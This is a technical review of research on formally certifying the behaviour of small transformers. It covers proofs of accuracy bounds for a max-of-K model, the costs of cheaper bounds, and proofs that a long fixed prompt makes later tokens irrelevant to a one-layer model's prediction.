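Gross and colleagues estimate that the whole computation takes about 2^25 floating-point operations for the example model, compared with 2^47 for running it on every sequence. They got these estimates by running their code on placeholder arrays, which have sizes but hold no numbers, and adding up the operations.

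The estimate for running every sequence looks too high. By a hand count, one pass through a model this small takes roughly 2^16 operations, so all 2^24 sequences take roughly 2^40. That matches the figure Gross and colleagues gave in a June 2024 post about the paper. By that count, the cubic proof takes about 2^15 times (some 30,000 times) fewer operations than running every sequence, rather than 2^22 times (about four million times) fewer.

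The saving matters for longer inputs but has little practical value for four. Gross told Filan that running every four-input sequence takes about a minute or a minute and a half.

### Certified accuracy

Gross and colleagues ran the algorithm on all 151 copies of the running model. They also trained 604 more models, 151 for each of four other combinations of input length and vocabulary size, and ran it on those. The average results are:

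| K | V | True accuracy | Certified accuracy | Operations for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 0.9992 | 0.953 | 2^25 |
| 5 | 64 | 0.9990 | 0.941 | 2^26 |
| 10 | 64 | 0.9988 | 0.914 | 2^28 |
| 20 | 64 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 2^29 |
| 10 | 128 | 0.9972 | 0.882 | 2^31 |

The true accuracy in the first row is exact. Gross and colleagues estimated the other four by importance sampling, which draws some kinds of sequences more often than others and then weights the results to correct for this. The certified accuracies don't depend on sampling, so an error in these estimates would affect how tight the bounds appear, but not whether they hold.

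The certified accuracy varies little between copies for short inputs. Its standard deviation is 0.009 for K = 4 and rises to 0.040 for K = 20.

The June 2024 post gives a higher figure for K = 4, 0.9845. Gross and colleagues revised the paper several times after that, and the final version, from December 2024, gives 0.9531.

For K = 4, the proof leaves 4.7% of sequences uncertified, while the model gets only 0.08% wrong. So the model is right on about 98% of the uncertified sequences, or around 770,000 of them. Still, this is by far the tightest of the proofs that take less compute than running the model on every sequence. The next best certifies about 70% of sequences.

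### Why longer inputs lower the bound

Some arithmetic helps to explain the size of these losses. Suppose exactly j of the smaller numbers fail in every group. If we add up the certified sequences over all the groups, the sum simplifies, and the certified accuracy comes to almost exactly:

(1 − j/V)^(n−1)

With V = 64, n = 4 and j = 1, this is 0.954, very close to the 0.953 that the algorithm certifies. So the running model loses about as much as it would if one number failed in each group. The number most likely to fail is the one just below the maximum, which gets the most attention of the smaller numbers. About 4.6% of all four-number sequences have that number before the query position.

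The actual failures need not be so regular, since some groups may have several and others none. But we can use the formula to compare the five rows:

| K | V | Certified accuracy | Failing numbers per group that would explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 0.953 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 64 | 0.941 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 64 | 0.914 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 64 | 0.884 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 128 | 0.882 | 1.8 |

For a vocabulary of 64, the certified accuracy falls as the input gets longer, even though the implied number of failures falls too. A longer sequence is more likely to include a failing number, and the algorithm does not certify any sequence that contains one. For example, if the maximum is 60 and one smaller number fails, that failure excludes 4.9% of the group when there are three positions to fill and 27% when there are 19.

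When the input is long, the tested case is also less like a typical sequence. With 19 positions to fill, the algorithm checks whether the model would be right if all 19 held 59, but 59 appears about 0.3 times on average in a random sequence from that group. A model could easily be right with one or two copies of 59 and wrong with 19, and the algorithm would then fail to certify any sequence that contains 59.

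We could reduce this loss by making the groups smaller. For example, we could divide each group according to how many copies it has of the number just below the maximum, and apply the pure-sequence theorem only to the rest. This would multiply the number of groups by at most n, so the amount of computation would still grow polynomially in n. Removing the wrong-answer shortcut would require more computation, multiplying the total by V.

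### Using the proof on other models

Gross and colleagues expect the theorems about softmax to apply to other tasks in which a model has to find one element of its input and report it.

Other kinds of tasks need new proofs. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes later work that obtained useful bounds for transformers that learned modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division) and more general group operations. More detailed explanations of how the models work led to tighter bounds. But people wrote all of these proofs by hand, which the paper identifies as the main bottleneck for larger models.

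## How much cheaper can the bound be made, and what is lost?

The cubic bound certifies 95.3% of the running model's inputs, but the computation it requires grows as V³. Although this hardly matters with a vocabulary of 64 tokens, with 200,000 tokens V³ is 8 × 10^15 and V² is 4 × 10^10, so removing one factor of V would save a great deal of computation. Gross and colleagues wrote 100 proofs whose computation grows more slowly than V³. The tightest certify about 70% of inputs on average, and those requiring the least computation certify about 28%. Each reduction in computation discards information about which quantities occur together, and some of these losses loosen the bound far more than others.

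### Why the score and the value come apart

For each query token q and maximum m, the cubic algorithm tries every number t smaller than m. The harm from t depends on its score, which depends on q, and on its value, which depends on m. Each of the three tokens has up to 64 options, so the number of combinations grows as V³.

A proof that takes less computation can only use tables with two indices. One table holds, for every q and every limit, the highest score of any number up to that limit. One pass along each row of EQKE fills it, since the highest score up to 30 is the larger of the highest score up to 29 and the score of 30. Another table holds the highest value of any number up to each limit. For each q and m, the program looks up one entry in each table. The two entries usually belong to different numbers, so the bound has to allow for a token that doesn't exist, like the earlier combination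 of A's value with B's score.

Theorem 15 in Gross et al. states that this is sound. They only sketch the proof, but a short argument is enough. Suppose some positions hold the maximum, with value v_m, and the others hold smaller numbers with values of at most v*. If the smaller numbers together get a share P of the attention, then:

s ≤ (1 − P) v_m + P v*

When v* is above v_m, the right-hand side grows with P, and P is largest when every smaller number has the highest available score. When v* is below v_m, the worst case is the lowest available score, so the program tabulates that score too. If the query token isn't the maximum, it counts as another smaller number. The position values and the direct path each add their own worst case.

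The value table is cruder than it needs to be. For each t, it uses the difference between the largest and smallest entries in row t of EVOU, regardless of the right answer. Gross and colleagues suggest a table indexed by both t and m, which would still take only V² compute, but they leave it for future work.

### Leaving a gap below the maximum

This bound would be useless if t could be any number below m. The number just below m gets about 1/3.4 as much attention as m, and we would have to assume that it also has the worst value of any smaller number. The program therefore chooses a gap g, considers only sequences in which every number other than m is at most m − g, and counts all other sequences as wrong.

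We can estimate the effect from the typical figures given earlier for the running model: attending to the maximum gives −7, the worst value of another number is about 43, and scores fall by 1.236 per step. The table assumes that the maximum appears once and the other three numbers are exactly g below it.

| Gap g | Bound on s | Share of all sequences that meet the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.3 | 100% |
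| 2 | 3.1 | 94% |
| 3 | −3.6 | 88% |
| 4 | −6.0 | 83% |
| 5 | −6.7 | 77% |

A gap of 3 is enough for the head alone, but the direct path may use up the remaining margin. A wider gap makes the test easier to pass and excludes more sequences.

The program can use a different gap for each combination of m, q and the number of smaller tokens. Finding the best gaps may take longer than running the model on every sequence, but any table of gaps gives a valid bound, so the proof only has to store and check the table. In the copy that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the gaps are usually between 1 and 5, and relying on them leaves about 6.9% of sequences uncertified. One of the sub-cubic proofs certifies 78.4% of sequences for that copy, so most of its loss comes from the other shortcuts.

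The printed algorithm also undercounts slightly, allowing m − g choices for each smaller number when there are m − g + 1 numbers from 0 to m − g. The bound is still sound, but if the program undercounts too, the published accuracies are a few percentage points lower than they could be.

### Subtracting a mean

Bounding parts of the model separately also ignores any cancellation between them. Suppose we want the largest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z). In the running model, x could be the query token, y the wrong answer and z the maximum, with f the effect of the direct path and g the effect of the head. Trying every combination of x, y and z takes on the order of V³ evaluations. Adding the largest f to the largest g takes only on the order of V², but the two may occur at different values of y, so their sum may exceed the true maximum.

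The solution is to move the part of f that depends only on y into g. Let h(y) be the average of f(x, y) over x. Then:

f(x, y) + g(y, z) = [h(y) + g(y, z)] + [f(x, y) − h(y)]

The sum is therefore at most the largest value of the first bracket plus the largest value of the second. Each bracket has only two variables, so the computation required still grows as V².

For example, let f(x, y) = k(y) + ε₁ and g(y, z) = −k(y) + ε₂, where k(y) is 10 for one wrong answer y and −10 for the other. Let ε₁ be 1 for half the values of x and −1 for the other half, and let ε₂ vary with z in the same way. The k(y) terms cancel in f + g, so its true maximum is 2. Adding the separate maxima gives 11 + 11 = 22, because f is largest at one wrong answer and g at the other. The mean trick sets h(y) = k(y), so f − h and g + h are each at most 1, and the bound is 2.

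The bound exceeds the true maximum by at most the largest value of f − h, where h(y) is the average of f(x, y) over x. For any y, some x makes f(x, y) at least h(y), so the true maximum is at least the largest value of h + g. The bound is therefore close to the true maximum when f barely depends on x.

The mean trick can give a looser bound when f depends strongly on x. Suppose g is always zero. At one value of y, f is either 10 or 0, depending on x, and at another it is always 10. The separate maxima give the right answer, 10, but the mean trick gives 10 + 5 = 15. Both bounds are sound, so we could compute both and keep the smaller one.

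The running model's direct path barely depends on the query token, so its average over query tokens captures most of its effect. The mean trick raises the average accuracy certified by the basic sub-cubic proof from 0.349 to 0.702, with about the same number of operations. The benefit is smaller for longer inputs. With 20 positions, certified accuracy rises only from 0.486 to 0.561.

The earlier split between token and position parts, which moved the average position embedding into the token part, is another use of this trick.

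### Bounding a matrix product without multiplying

The basic sub-cubic proof still multiplies out EQKE, EVOU and EU. Computing each one takes operations proportional to V²d, where d is the length of the model's vectors (32 here). To use fewer operations, we have to bound the entries of a product without computing them.

For scores as well as logits, we only need differences between two entries in the same row. For a product AB, the difference between columns i and j in row p is:

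(AB)_{p,i} − (AB)_{p,j} = Σ A_{p,k} (B_{k,i} − B_{k,j}), where the sum runs over k

The bracket is at most the largest entry in row k of B minus the smallest, which we can call the range of that row. If A_{p,k} is negative, the product is largest when the bracket is at its most negative, which is minus the range. Either way:

(AB)_{p,i} − (AB)_{p,j} ≤ Σ |A_{p,k}| × (range of row k of B)

We calculate each range once and reuse it for every row of A. For the direct path, A is the 64 × 32 matrix E_q and B is the 32 × 64 matrix U. Computing AB takes 131,072 multiplications, while the bound takes 2,048, plus one pass over U to find the ranges.

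This shortcut loosens the bound because it ignores another cancellation, the one between terms of the product. Let a row of A be (2, −1), and let the rows of B be (3, 1) and (5, 0). The product is (1, 2), whose entries differ by 1. The rows of B have ranges 2 and 5, so the bound on that difference is |2| × 2 + |−1| × 5 = 9. The bound is tight only if every term has its largest difference between the same two columns and in the same direction.

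If the rows of A are similar, it also helps to subtract their mean. We can multiply the mean by B exactly, which takes little compute because the mean is a single row, and use the row-difference bound only for what remains.

Bounding the direct path this way lowers the certified accuracy from 0.702 to 0.633. The variant labeled "SVD only" in the paper certifies an accuracy of only 0.0000034, or about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. That is roughly how many sequences consist of a single repeated number that the head copies reliably.

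### One pattern for the attention scores

EQKE has more structure to exploit, because a single pattern describes almost all of it:

EQKE(q, t) ≈ σ × u_q × k_t

Here σ is the first singular value, u_q describes the query token, and k_t describes the attended token. The approximation needs 64 numbers for the query tokens and 64 for the attended tokens, instead of a 64 × 64 table. The program can find the approximation from the factors of EQKE in about Vd² operations, without multiplying them out.

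The proof must also allow for the remainder, EQKE minus this approximation. Two entries in the same row of any matrix differ by at most √2 times the matrix's largest singular value, because the vector that subtracts one entry from the other has length √2. In the closely studied copy, the remainder's largest singular value is just under 15, so the entries differ by at most about 21. Dividing by √32, as the model does, gives a score error of up to 3.7. The score changes by about that much over three steps in token size, so we have to widen the gap by about three.

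A more accurate approximation should give a tighter bound. Gross and colleagues tested this across their 151 copies by comparing the ratio of the first two singular values with the bound's tightness (certified accuracy divided by true accuracy). For the strategy that uses the √2 bound, a linear fit explains 41% of the variation in tightness (R² = 0.41). It predicts that tightness rises by about 2.6 percentage points when the singular value ratio rises by 130, its standard deviation across copies. In the models with other input lengths and vocabulary sizes, R² ranges from 0.22 to 0.42.

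The researchers take this correlation as evidence that more faithful interpretations give tighter bounds for proofs of the same length. But some of the correlation is built in, because this strategy's error term is √2 times the second singular value. The result shows that this error matters in practice, but it is weaker evidence for a general link between faithful interpretations and tighter bounds.

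### Small errors that multiply

The √2 bound treats the whole remainder as error. Gross and colleagues reduce the remainder by removing the main patterns from each of the four factors of EQKE: the query-side embeddings, W_Q, W_K and the key-side embeddings. Multiplying out the pieces gives 35 simple products, which take little compute to evaluate exactly, and one product of four leftover matrices.

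This last product is tiny. In the closely studied copy, two entries in the same row never differ by more than 1.85. But finding that out requires multiplying the matrices, and the cheaper bounds are much higher:

| Bound on the leftover product | Largest difference in a row | Score error | Steps in token size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out | 1.85 | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| Multiply some factors, then use the row-difference bound | 7.94 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
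| √2 × the product's largest singular value | 10.7 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| √2 × the four factors' largest singular values, multiplied together | 43 | 7.6 | 6 |
| Row-difference bound, one factor at a time | 97 | 17 | 14 |
| √2 × the four factors' Frobenius norms, multiplied together | 2,732 | 483 | 390 |

(The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Removing one more pattern from the factors lowers the 7.94 to 5.67.)

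The bound in the last row is too loose to be useful. The scores of the smallest and largest numbers differ by only about 78, so an error of 483 would allow any number to get nearly all the attention. The bound is this loose mainly because the factors are bounded separately and the bounds are then multiplied. Applying the Frobenius norm to the finished product gives a bound of only about 17. Each leftover factor is small compared with what the program removed from it, but the Frobenius norms of the four factors are still about 10, 4, 4 and 10.

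Each entry of the leftover product is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms, one for each path through the three inner dimensions. If the terms had the same size and random signs, they would mostly cancel, leaving a total about √32,768 ≈ 181 times the size of one term. A worst-case bound that doesn't use the signs has to cover the case where all 32,768 terms have the same sign, so it is about 181 times larger than that total.

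The leftover matrices look much like noise, but not entirely. Replacing their entries with random numbers of similar sizes gave a largest difference in a row that averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The real figure, 1.85, is about four standard deviations higher. The errors are larger for large numbers, perhaps because large maxima tend to have more room below them and the model can tolerate more noise there. But the factor-by-factor bound would be roughly as loose even for purely random matrices, because it depends on the sizes of the entries and ignores their signs.

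Gross and colleagues call this the problem of compounding structureless errors, and they speculate that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. In the main text, they write that approximating the factors separately leads to a trivial bound, but their proof still certifies 31.6% of sequences when the row-difference bound is applied one factor at a time.

The gap roughly accounts for the other sequences. Adding 14 steps raises the required gap from 3 to 17, so every smaller number must be at least 17 below the maximum, which is true of 31.6% of sequences. The exact match is a coincidence, because the proof also has other losses and the 14 steps come from a single copy.

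### What the savings buy

The results for K = 4, averaged over the 151 copies, are:

| Proof | Cost of QK circuit | Cost of direct path | Cost of OV circuit | Certified accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic sub-cubic | V²d | V²d | V²d | 0.702 | 2^21 |
| Same, without the mean trick | V²d | V²d | V²d | 0.349 | 2^21 |
| Low-rank QK | Vd² | V²d | V²d | 0.675 | 2^22 |
| Cheaper direct path | V²d | Vd | V²d | 0.633 | 2^21 |
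| Low-rank QK and cheaper direct path | Vd² | Vd | V²d | 0.610 | 2^21 |
| QK bounded one factor at a time | Vd | V²d | V²d | 0.316 | 2^21 |
| Cheapest combination | Vd | Vd | V²d | 0.283 | 2^21 |

Every proof in the table also uses about V²n² operations for softmax. The QK circuit and the direct path can each take as few as Vd operations, which is proportional to the size of the embedding matrices and so little more work than reading the weights. The OV circuit takes V²d operations in every proof.

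Going from a cubic to a sub-cubic bound reduces the number of operations from 2^25 to 2^21, a factor of 16. With ten positions and a vocabulary of 128, it reduces the number from 2^31 to 2^24, a factor of 128, but the certified accuracy drops from 0.882 to 0.622.

The later reductions in computation are negligible at this size. The certified accuracy falls from 0.702 to 0.283, but the operation count, rounded to a power of two, stays the same. A much larger vocabulary wouldn't help much either, because reducing the operations in the other two parts can't change how fast the total grows as long as the OV circuit takes V²d operations.

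The OV circuit is harder to compress because copying a number takes more than one pattern. The head can prefer larger numbers using a single pattern, but to copy a number it has to distinguish that number from 63 others, using vectors with 32 entries. Gross and colleagues attribute their failure to shorten this part partly to not understanding how the copying works, and they think shortening it would need a more sophisticated geometric check. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, which tries to derive proofs automatically from learned features of small language models, also leaves the OV circuit as an open problem.

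### Do shorter proofs need more understanding?

Gross and colleagues conclude from these results that shorter proofs both require and provide more understanding of how a model works. To measure understanding, they count the numbers that still have to be looked up given a proof's assumptions about the model's structure, and they call this count the unexplained dimensionality.

Across the three groups of proofs, shorter proofs leave less unexplained. Running the model on every sequence assumes nothing, so it leaves 64 logits unexplained for each of 2^24 sequences, or 2^30 numbers in total. The cubic proof leaves about 2^14, roughly the 12,800 entries of the five matrices. The sub-cubic proofs leave 2^12 or 2^13.

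The relation is much less clear within the sub-cubic group. The low-rank QK proof leaves fewer numbers unexplained than the basic one (2^12 versus 2^13) but takes slightly more operations. The evidence for the claim therefore comes mostly from the large differences between the three groups.

These experiments also cannot show that short proofs require understanding, because the researchers designed all 102 strategies themselves and nearly all of them rely on the same interpretation of the model. A short, tight proof based on something else may exist. The row-difference bound, which allowed the largest reductions in computation, is general linear algebra that would apply to any product of matrices.

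Within a class of proofs, a more faithful interpretation of the model goes with a tighter bound on accuracy. Across all the proofs, however, more understanding goes with looser bounds, because the researchers use it to compress the model further, and compression usually loses something. The proofs that use the most understanding therefore have some of the worst bounds. Gross and colleagues describe this in their Appendix A.3 as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined.

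This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the claim difficult to test. If a short proof gives a poor bound, the cause could be either the compression or a gap in our understanding. A fair comparison has to use proofs of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the same idea as a frontier, the best bound available at each proof length. A good explanation should improve the bound available at a given length.

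By this standard, the mean trick is good evidence. It uses the fact that the direct path barely depends on the query token, and it doubles the certified accuracy, from 0.349 to 0.702, with about the same amount of compute. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) provides similar evidence. It turned rival explanations of these networks into proofs, and its new explanation gave tighter bounds and shorter proofs.

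There is less evidence that proofs provide understanding. We can learn something by checking which strategy works best for a given copy. For example, if replacing every row of EU by the average row hardly affects the bound, the direct path must be nearly the same for all query tokens. But the researchers had already seen this in plots of the matrix, and they acknowledge that their proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights.

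A proof can also leave out the part of an explanation that people find most informative. The main pattern of EQKE rises with the size of the attended number, but Gross and colleagues point out that their proofs don't require anyone to notice this. The program computes the pattern and checks the numbers, so they wouldn't expect an automated search for short proofs to discover the trend either.

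## When can a fixed prompt be proved to make the remaining tokens irrelevant?

The bounds so far prove that a model gives the right answer, but similar bounds can prove that part of the input has no effect on the answer, right or wrong. If a long fixed prompt receives nearly all of the attention, the few tokens after it may be unable to change the prediction, whatever they are. When this happens, Stambler and colleagues say the prompt "overwhelms" the model, and they give two algorithms for proving it about a trained one-layer transformer. One allows any text after the prompt. The other, the only one used in their experiment, allows only reorderings of a known passage.

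### What the proof has to show

The input starts with a fixed string, continues with some free tokens and ends with a fixed query token. The string overwhelms the model if the model predicts the same next token for every choice of up to n_free free tokens. Each run of the algorithm covers one input length, so a complete proof takes one run for each number of free tokens up to n_free.

Such a proof can show that a model must fail at a task. If the task is PARITY and the free tokens are bits, flipping one bit changes the right answer but not the prediction, so the model is wrong on exactly half of the fillings. The question can also be the fixed string, with the prompt as the free part. If the question overwhelms the model and the model's answer is wrong, no prompt of the same length can correct that answer. Stambler and colleagues also suggest that safety evaluators could look for strings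 that make a model ignore part of its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions).

The algorithms check a given string but don't search for one, and searching for prompts is hard in general. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether any prompt of limited length makes a fixed transformer solve a given task to within a given loss. It also proves that if a prompt is much longer than the task, a transformer will, with high probability, give the same answer to every query with the same length and last token. Overwhelming should therefore be common with very long prompts, even in models with many layers. But a result about most prompts can't confirm that a particular prompt overwhelms a particular trained model.

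### Half the gap between the top two logits

The algorithm runs the model on any one filling of the remaining tokens and measures the gap G between the two highest logits. It then computes W, an upper bound on how much any single logit can differ between two fillings. The highest logit can fall by at most W and any other can rise by at most W, so the lead can shrink by at most 2W. If W is less than G/2, the prediction is the same for every filling. Otherwise the algorithm returns "inconclusive".

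If the gap is 20, for example, a W of 9 proves the property but a W of 11 does not. The test is stricter than necessary because it bounds each logit separately, so W includes changes that all the logits share. If we bounded the differences between logits, as Gross and colleagues do, we could compare the bound with the whole gap.

### Bounding layer normalization

The model first applies layer normalization. The attention heads, an MLP and a skip path (this model's direct path) each take the normalized vectors as input, and the model adds their outputs.

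Layer normalization replaces each entry x of a vector by Bx + S, with

B = γ / √(variance + ε) and S = β − B × mean

Here γ and β are learned numbers and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The paper's appendix takes the mean and variance of each embedding entry across all positions in the sequence. Every free token therefore affects B and S, and through them the vectors of all other tokens, including the query.

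To bound the mean of an entry, the algorithm gives every free position the entry's lowest value in the vocabulary, then its highest. It bounds the variance similarly, using the range for the mean, and then converts both ranges into ranges for B and S.

Suppose 90 of 100 tokens are fixed, and some entry is 1 for half of them and −1 for the other half. Across the vocabulary, the entry ranges from −3 to 3. The ten free tokens can move the mean by up to 0.3 in either direction, and the algorithm's formulas put the variance between 0.9 and 2.61. If γ is 1 and ε is negligible, this puts B between 0.62 and 1.05. The formula overestimates the largest variance because it uses the worst mean for each token separately, although all tokens share one mean. The actual variance is at most 1.8, so B is at least about 0.75. Even with this exact range, the ten free tokens can change the scale of this entry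 by about 40% for every token in the sequence.

Layer normalization has made transformers difficult to verify from the start. Shi and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation from their models because that step loosened the certified bounds. The modified models had much tighter certified bounds and were about as accurate as the originals.

Most transformers, however, normalize each token's vector separately. Zhang and colleagues note that no entry of a vector with d entries can then exceed √(d − 1), or about 22.6 when d = 512, before the learned weight and bias are applied. Rotary encoding adds nothing to the embeddings, so the normalized vector depends only on the token and we can look it up in a table. Free tokens could not affect the query's vector, and the MLP and skip path would be constant.

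It is unclear whether the trained model normalizes each token separately or normalizes across positions. Stambler and colleagues write that it closely follows GPT-NeoX, an open language model that normalizes each token separately, and the two differences they list do not include normalizing across positions. If the model does normalize each token separately, the level test would give the exact worst case for a single head, which would make arbitrary free text a much easier case than it is in their first algorithm.

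If a sequence repeats one token throughout, normalizing across positions gives the vector β whichever token it is, because every entry equals its mean. Under the paper's theorem on long repetitions, the output of a model without position encoding converges to a fixed one if the fixed string and the query repeat a single token and the free tokens become a vanishing share of the input. With this normalization, that fixed output is the same for every repeated token, so it depends on neither the fixed string nor the free tokens.

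### Bounding the scores

The algorithm next computes a range for each attention score. Rotary encoding makes this only slightly harder, because we can combine the rotation with the query and key matrices into one known matrix for each position. For a fixed position, the algorithm bounds the score of the known token. For a free position, it does the same for every token in the vocabulary and keeps the lowest and highest results.

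The difficulty comes from B and S, which affect both the query's vector and the other token's. With 512 entries in each vector, the score is a sum of 512 × 512 = 262,144 products. The algorithm bounds each product separately by trying the lowest and highest values of both factors, then adds up the results. The same entry can have its highest value in one product and its lowest in another, which no real sequence allows. As with the faster bounds on matrix products, the terms can no longer cancel.

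### Attention on two groups of positions

The range formulas for a single attention weight also work for groups. Let F be the total exponential weight of the fixed positions, including the query, and let R be the total for the free positions. Then:

largest free share = R_max / (F_min + R_max)

smallest free share = R_min / (F_max + R_min)

The fixed positions get the rest.

Suppose the earlier head with tokens A and B has 20 free positions, and the fixed string is 100 copies of the right token, which has a value of −10 and a score of 2. F is then 738.9. R is 20 if every free position holds A and 54.4 if every one holds B, so the free positions together get between 2.6% and 6.9% of the attention.

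This gives a bound on the head contribution s. The attention on the fixed tokens can change by 4.2 percentage points, which changes their contribution by at most 0.042 × 10 ≈ 0.42. The free tokens have values of magnitude at most 2, so their contribution lies between −0.137 and 0.137 and can change by at most 0.27. Together, these changes can shift s by at most 0.70.

| Copies of the right token | Largest free share | Bound on the change in s | True largest change in s |
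|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.0% | 5.02 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 42.4% | 3.80 | 2.11 |
| 100 | 6.9% | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| 500 | 1.5% | 0.15 | 0.09 |

With 100 copies, s is below −9 for every filling. If the direct path favours neither answer, a change of 0.70 is far too small to reverse the prediction.

*Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) applies a similar argument to padding tokens inserted into a prompt. Its bound on the change in a head's output depends on how many padding tokens there are and how their scores compare with the other tokens' scores, but not on what the padding means.

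### A gap in the proof for arbitrary text

For a real head, the bound replaces the values 10 and 2 with the largest entry of any value vector. When normalization varies, the value vectors of the fixed tokens also change, so the bound has a third term to account for this change.

The first term is wrong for arbitrary free text because it assumes that the contribution of the fixed tokens can change only as much as their total attention does. This holds if their scores are constant, because all their weights then grow or shrink by the same factor. But free tokens that alter the normalization also alter the scores of the fixed tokens, so attention can move from one fixed token to another.

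Suppose two fixed tokens have values of 5 and −5, and the free tokens get almost no attention. If a change in normalization moves the fixed tokens' weights from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6, their contribution falls from 1 to −1. The first term allows for almost no change, because the total attention on the fixed tokens stays at almost exactly 1, and neither of the other terms covers this shift.

The algorithm for arbitrary text is therefore not sound as published. We could repair it by bounding each fixed token's weight separately and adding up the ranges, but the result would be looser. The problem doesn't arise for reorderings, or for models that normalize each token separately.

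The printed formula also has two smaller errors. It omits the value matrix from the first term, and it multiplies the third term by the attention on the free tokens instead of the fixed ones. The proof steps in the appendix are correct on both points. Stambler and colleagues last revised the paper in May 2025.

### Adding the MLP and the skip path

The MLP and the skip path read only the query's vector. The query token is fixed, so this vector changes only through normalization. Let W_x be the most that any of its entries can change and W_attn the bound for attention. The bound on the logits is then:

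W = L_U × (W_attn + L_MLP × W_x + W_x)

L_MLP and L_U are Lipschitz constants for the MLP and the final matrix U. A Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a function can multiply the difference between two inputs.

For U, the constant L_U is the largest sum of absolute weights leading to any one logit. If a logit depended on 512 weights of size 0.05, the constant would be 25.6. If the signs of the weights and of the changes were random, the typical effect would be about 1.1 times the size of a change in one entry, so the actual factor may be many times smaller than L_U. With separate normalization, we could reduce this gap by multiplying each token's value vector by U beforehand, as Gross and colleagues do to get EVOU.

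W_x is also larger than necessary because its formula uses the largest change in any vocabulary token's vector, even though we know the query token.

### When the free tokens can only change places

The second algorithm allows the tokens of a known passage to appear in any order. Reordering tokens does not change the mean or variance of any embedding entry, so B and S are constant under either kind of normalization. The query's vector is then constant, so the MLP and the skip path add nothing to W. Each fixed token also keeps its score and its value. Only the scores of the free tokens change, because rotary encoding makes each score depend on the token's distance from the query.

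This restricted property still matters for some tasks. Stambler and colleagues give the example of two lines of code, one that sets a variable a to 1 and one that uses a to calculate b. The program works only if the line that sets a comes first. A model that gives the same prediction for every order of the tokens cannot be used to determine which line comes first.

To bound the attention on the free tokens, we need the largest and smallest values of R over all orders. A simple method picks the best token for each position separately, but it may use the same token several times. Here is a made-up example with three free tokens, showing the exponential weight of each token at each position:

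| Token | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| y | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| z | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The simple method gives a maximum R of 15, by putting x in all three positions, and a minimum of 5. If we use each token once, the largest R is 12, from the order y, x, z, and the smallest is 8, from z, y, x. If the fixed positions have a total exponential weight of 88, the free share is between 8.3% and 12%, while the simple method gives a wider range of 5.4% to 14.6%.

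With many tokens, we can't try every order, so Stambler and colleagues use a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. The program may split a token between positions, for example by putting half of x at position 1 and half at position 2. The shares of each token must add up to 1, and so must the shares at each position. (In the printed version, the sum over tokens is inside the exponential, which must be a misprint, since the program would not match the problem it is meant to solve.)

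This program gives the exact range of R, although the paper treats it as a relaxation, which gives a valid bound but might overestimate the range. The exponential of each score is a constant, so the task is an assignment problem. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, any table of shares that satisfies the constraints is a weighted average of actual orders. Its R is the same weighted average of the R values for those orders, so it lies between the smallest and largest of them. The free share increases with R, so its range is exact too.

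All the remaining looseness comes from later steps, where the algorithm replaces the value vectors with their largest entry and multiplies by L_U. For a model with one head, we could avoid this by using the level test. At a given level L, we would find the order with the largest sum of (v − L)e^z, which is another assignment problem. Repeating this for each wrong answer would show exactly whether any order changes the prediction. With several heads, adding up their separate worst cases would still give a valid bound.

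### The experiment

Stambler and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with vectors of 512 entries on AG News, a collection of news texts, for 20 passes through the training data. They used two free passages of 24 words each, one based on the "To be or not to be" speech from *Hamlet* and one from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. The query token was a question mark. The fixed strings had up to 500 tokens and were of three kinds:

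- randomly chosen letters, digits and punctuation
- sentences from the AG News test set
- the words "what is it", repeated

For short fixed strings, W was around 1,000, too large to prove anything because the gap between the top two logits was at most about 30. W changed little until the input reached about 180 tokens, then dropped sharply, and dropped again at about 350. For the longest inputs, W was between roughly 0.01 and 1, depending on the strings, and the algorithm could certify that the model predicts the same token for every order of the free passage. W decreased steadily only for the repeated string. The linear program helped most with AG News sentences followed by the Hemingway passage.

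The length of the string alone can't explain drops this large. If the scores stayed about the same, a string five times as long would reduce the free share by a factor of about five, as in the last rows of the earlier table. But for the repeated string and the *Hamlet* passage, W fell by a factor of roughly 100,000. For that to happen, the free tokens' scores must fall by about 10 relative to the highest scores among the fixed tokens. Stambler and colleagues do not explain the drops, but the drops occur at about the same lengths for all six combinations of strings, which suggests that the position encoding causes them, not the text.

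The experiment certified only reorderings of the words in the *Hamlet* passage, which have more than 10^21 possible orders. That is far more cases than anyone could run, but far fewer than the roughly 10^107 ways to fill 24 free positions with the model's BERT tokenizer, which has about 30,000 tokens. Nobody has yet shown that any of these fixed strings makes the model ignore a different passage.

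The certified property is also easier to satisfy than it may seem. Without rotary encoding, a one-layer model of this kind would give the same output for every order, even with no fixed string, because attention takes a weighted average and each token would keep its weight. The certificates therefore show that rotary encoding has too little effect on the free tokens to change the prediction. Stambler and colleagues do not report how much the logits vary when the passage is reordered, so we can't tell how tight W is. The printed formula for reorderings also leaves out the value matrix, and if their program does the same, the certificates are not reliable.

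The researchers also tested whether the property lasts as the model generates text. They started with certified inputs of about 480 tokens and added each new token to the fixed string. For the *Hamlet* passage with random or repeated strings, W stayed nearly constant and the certificate held for all of the roughly ten new tokens. For the Hemingway passage, and for fixed strings from AG News, W rose after a few tokens and the proof failed. The prediction may still have been the same for every order, since a failed test doesn't show otherwise.

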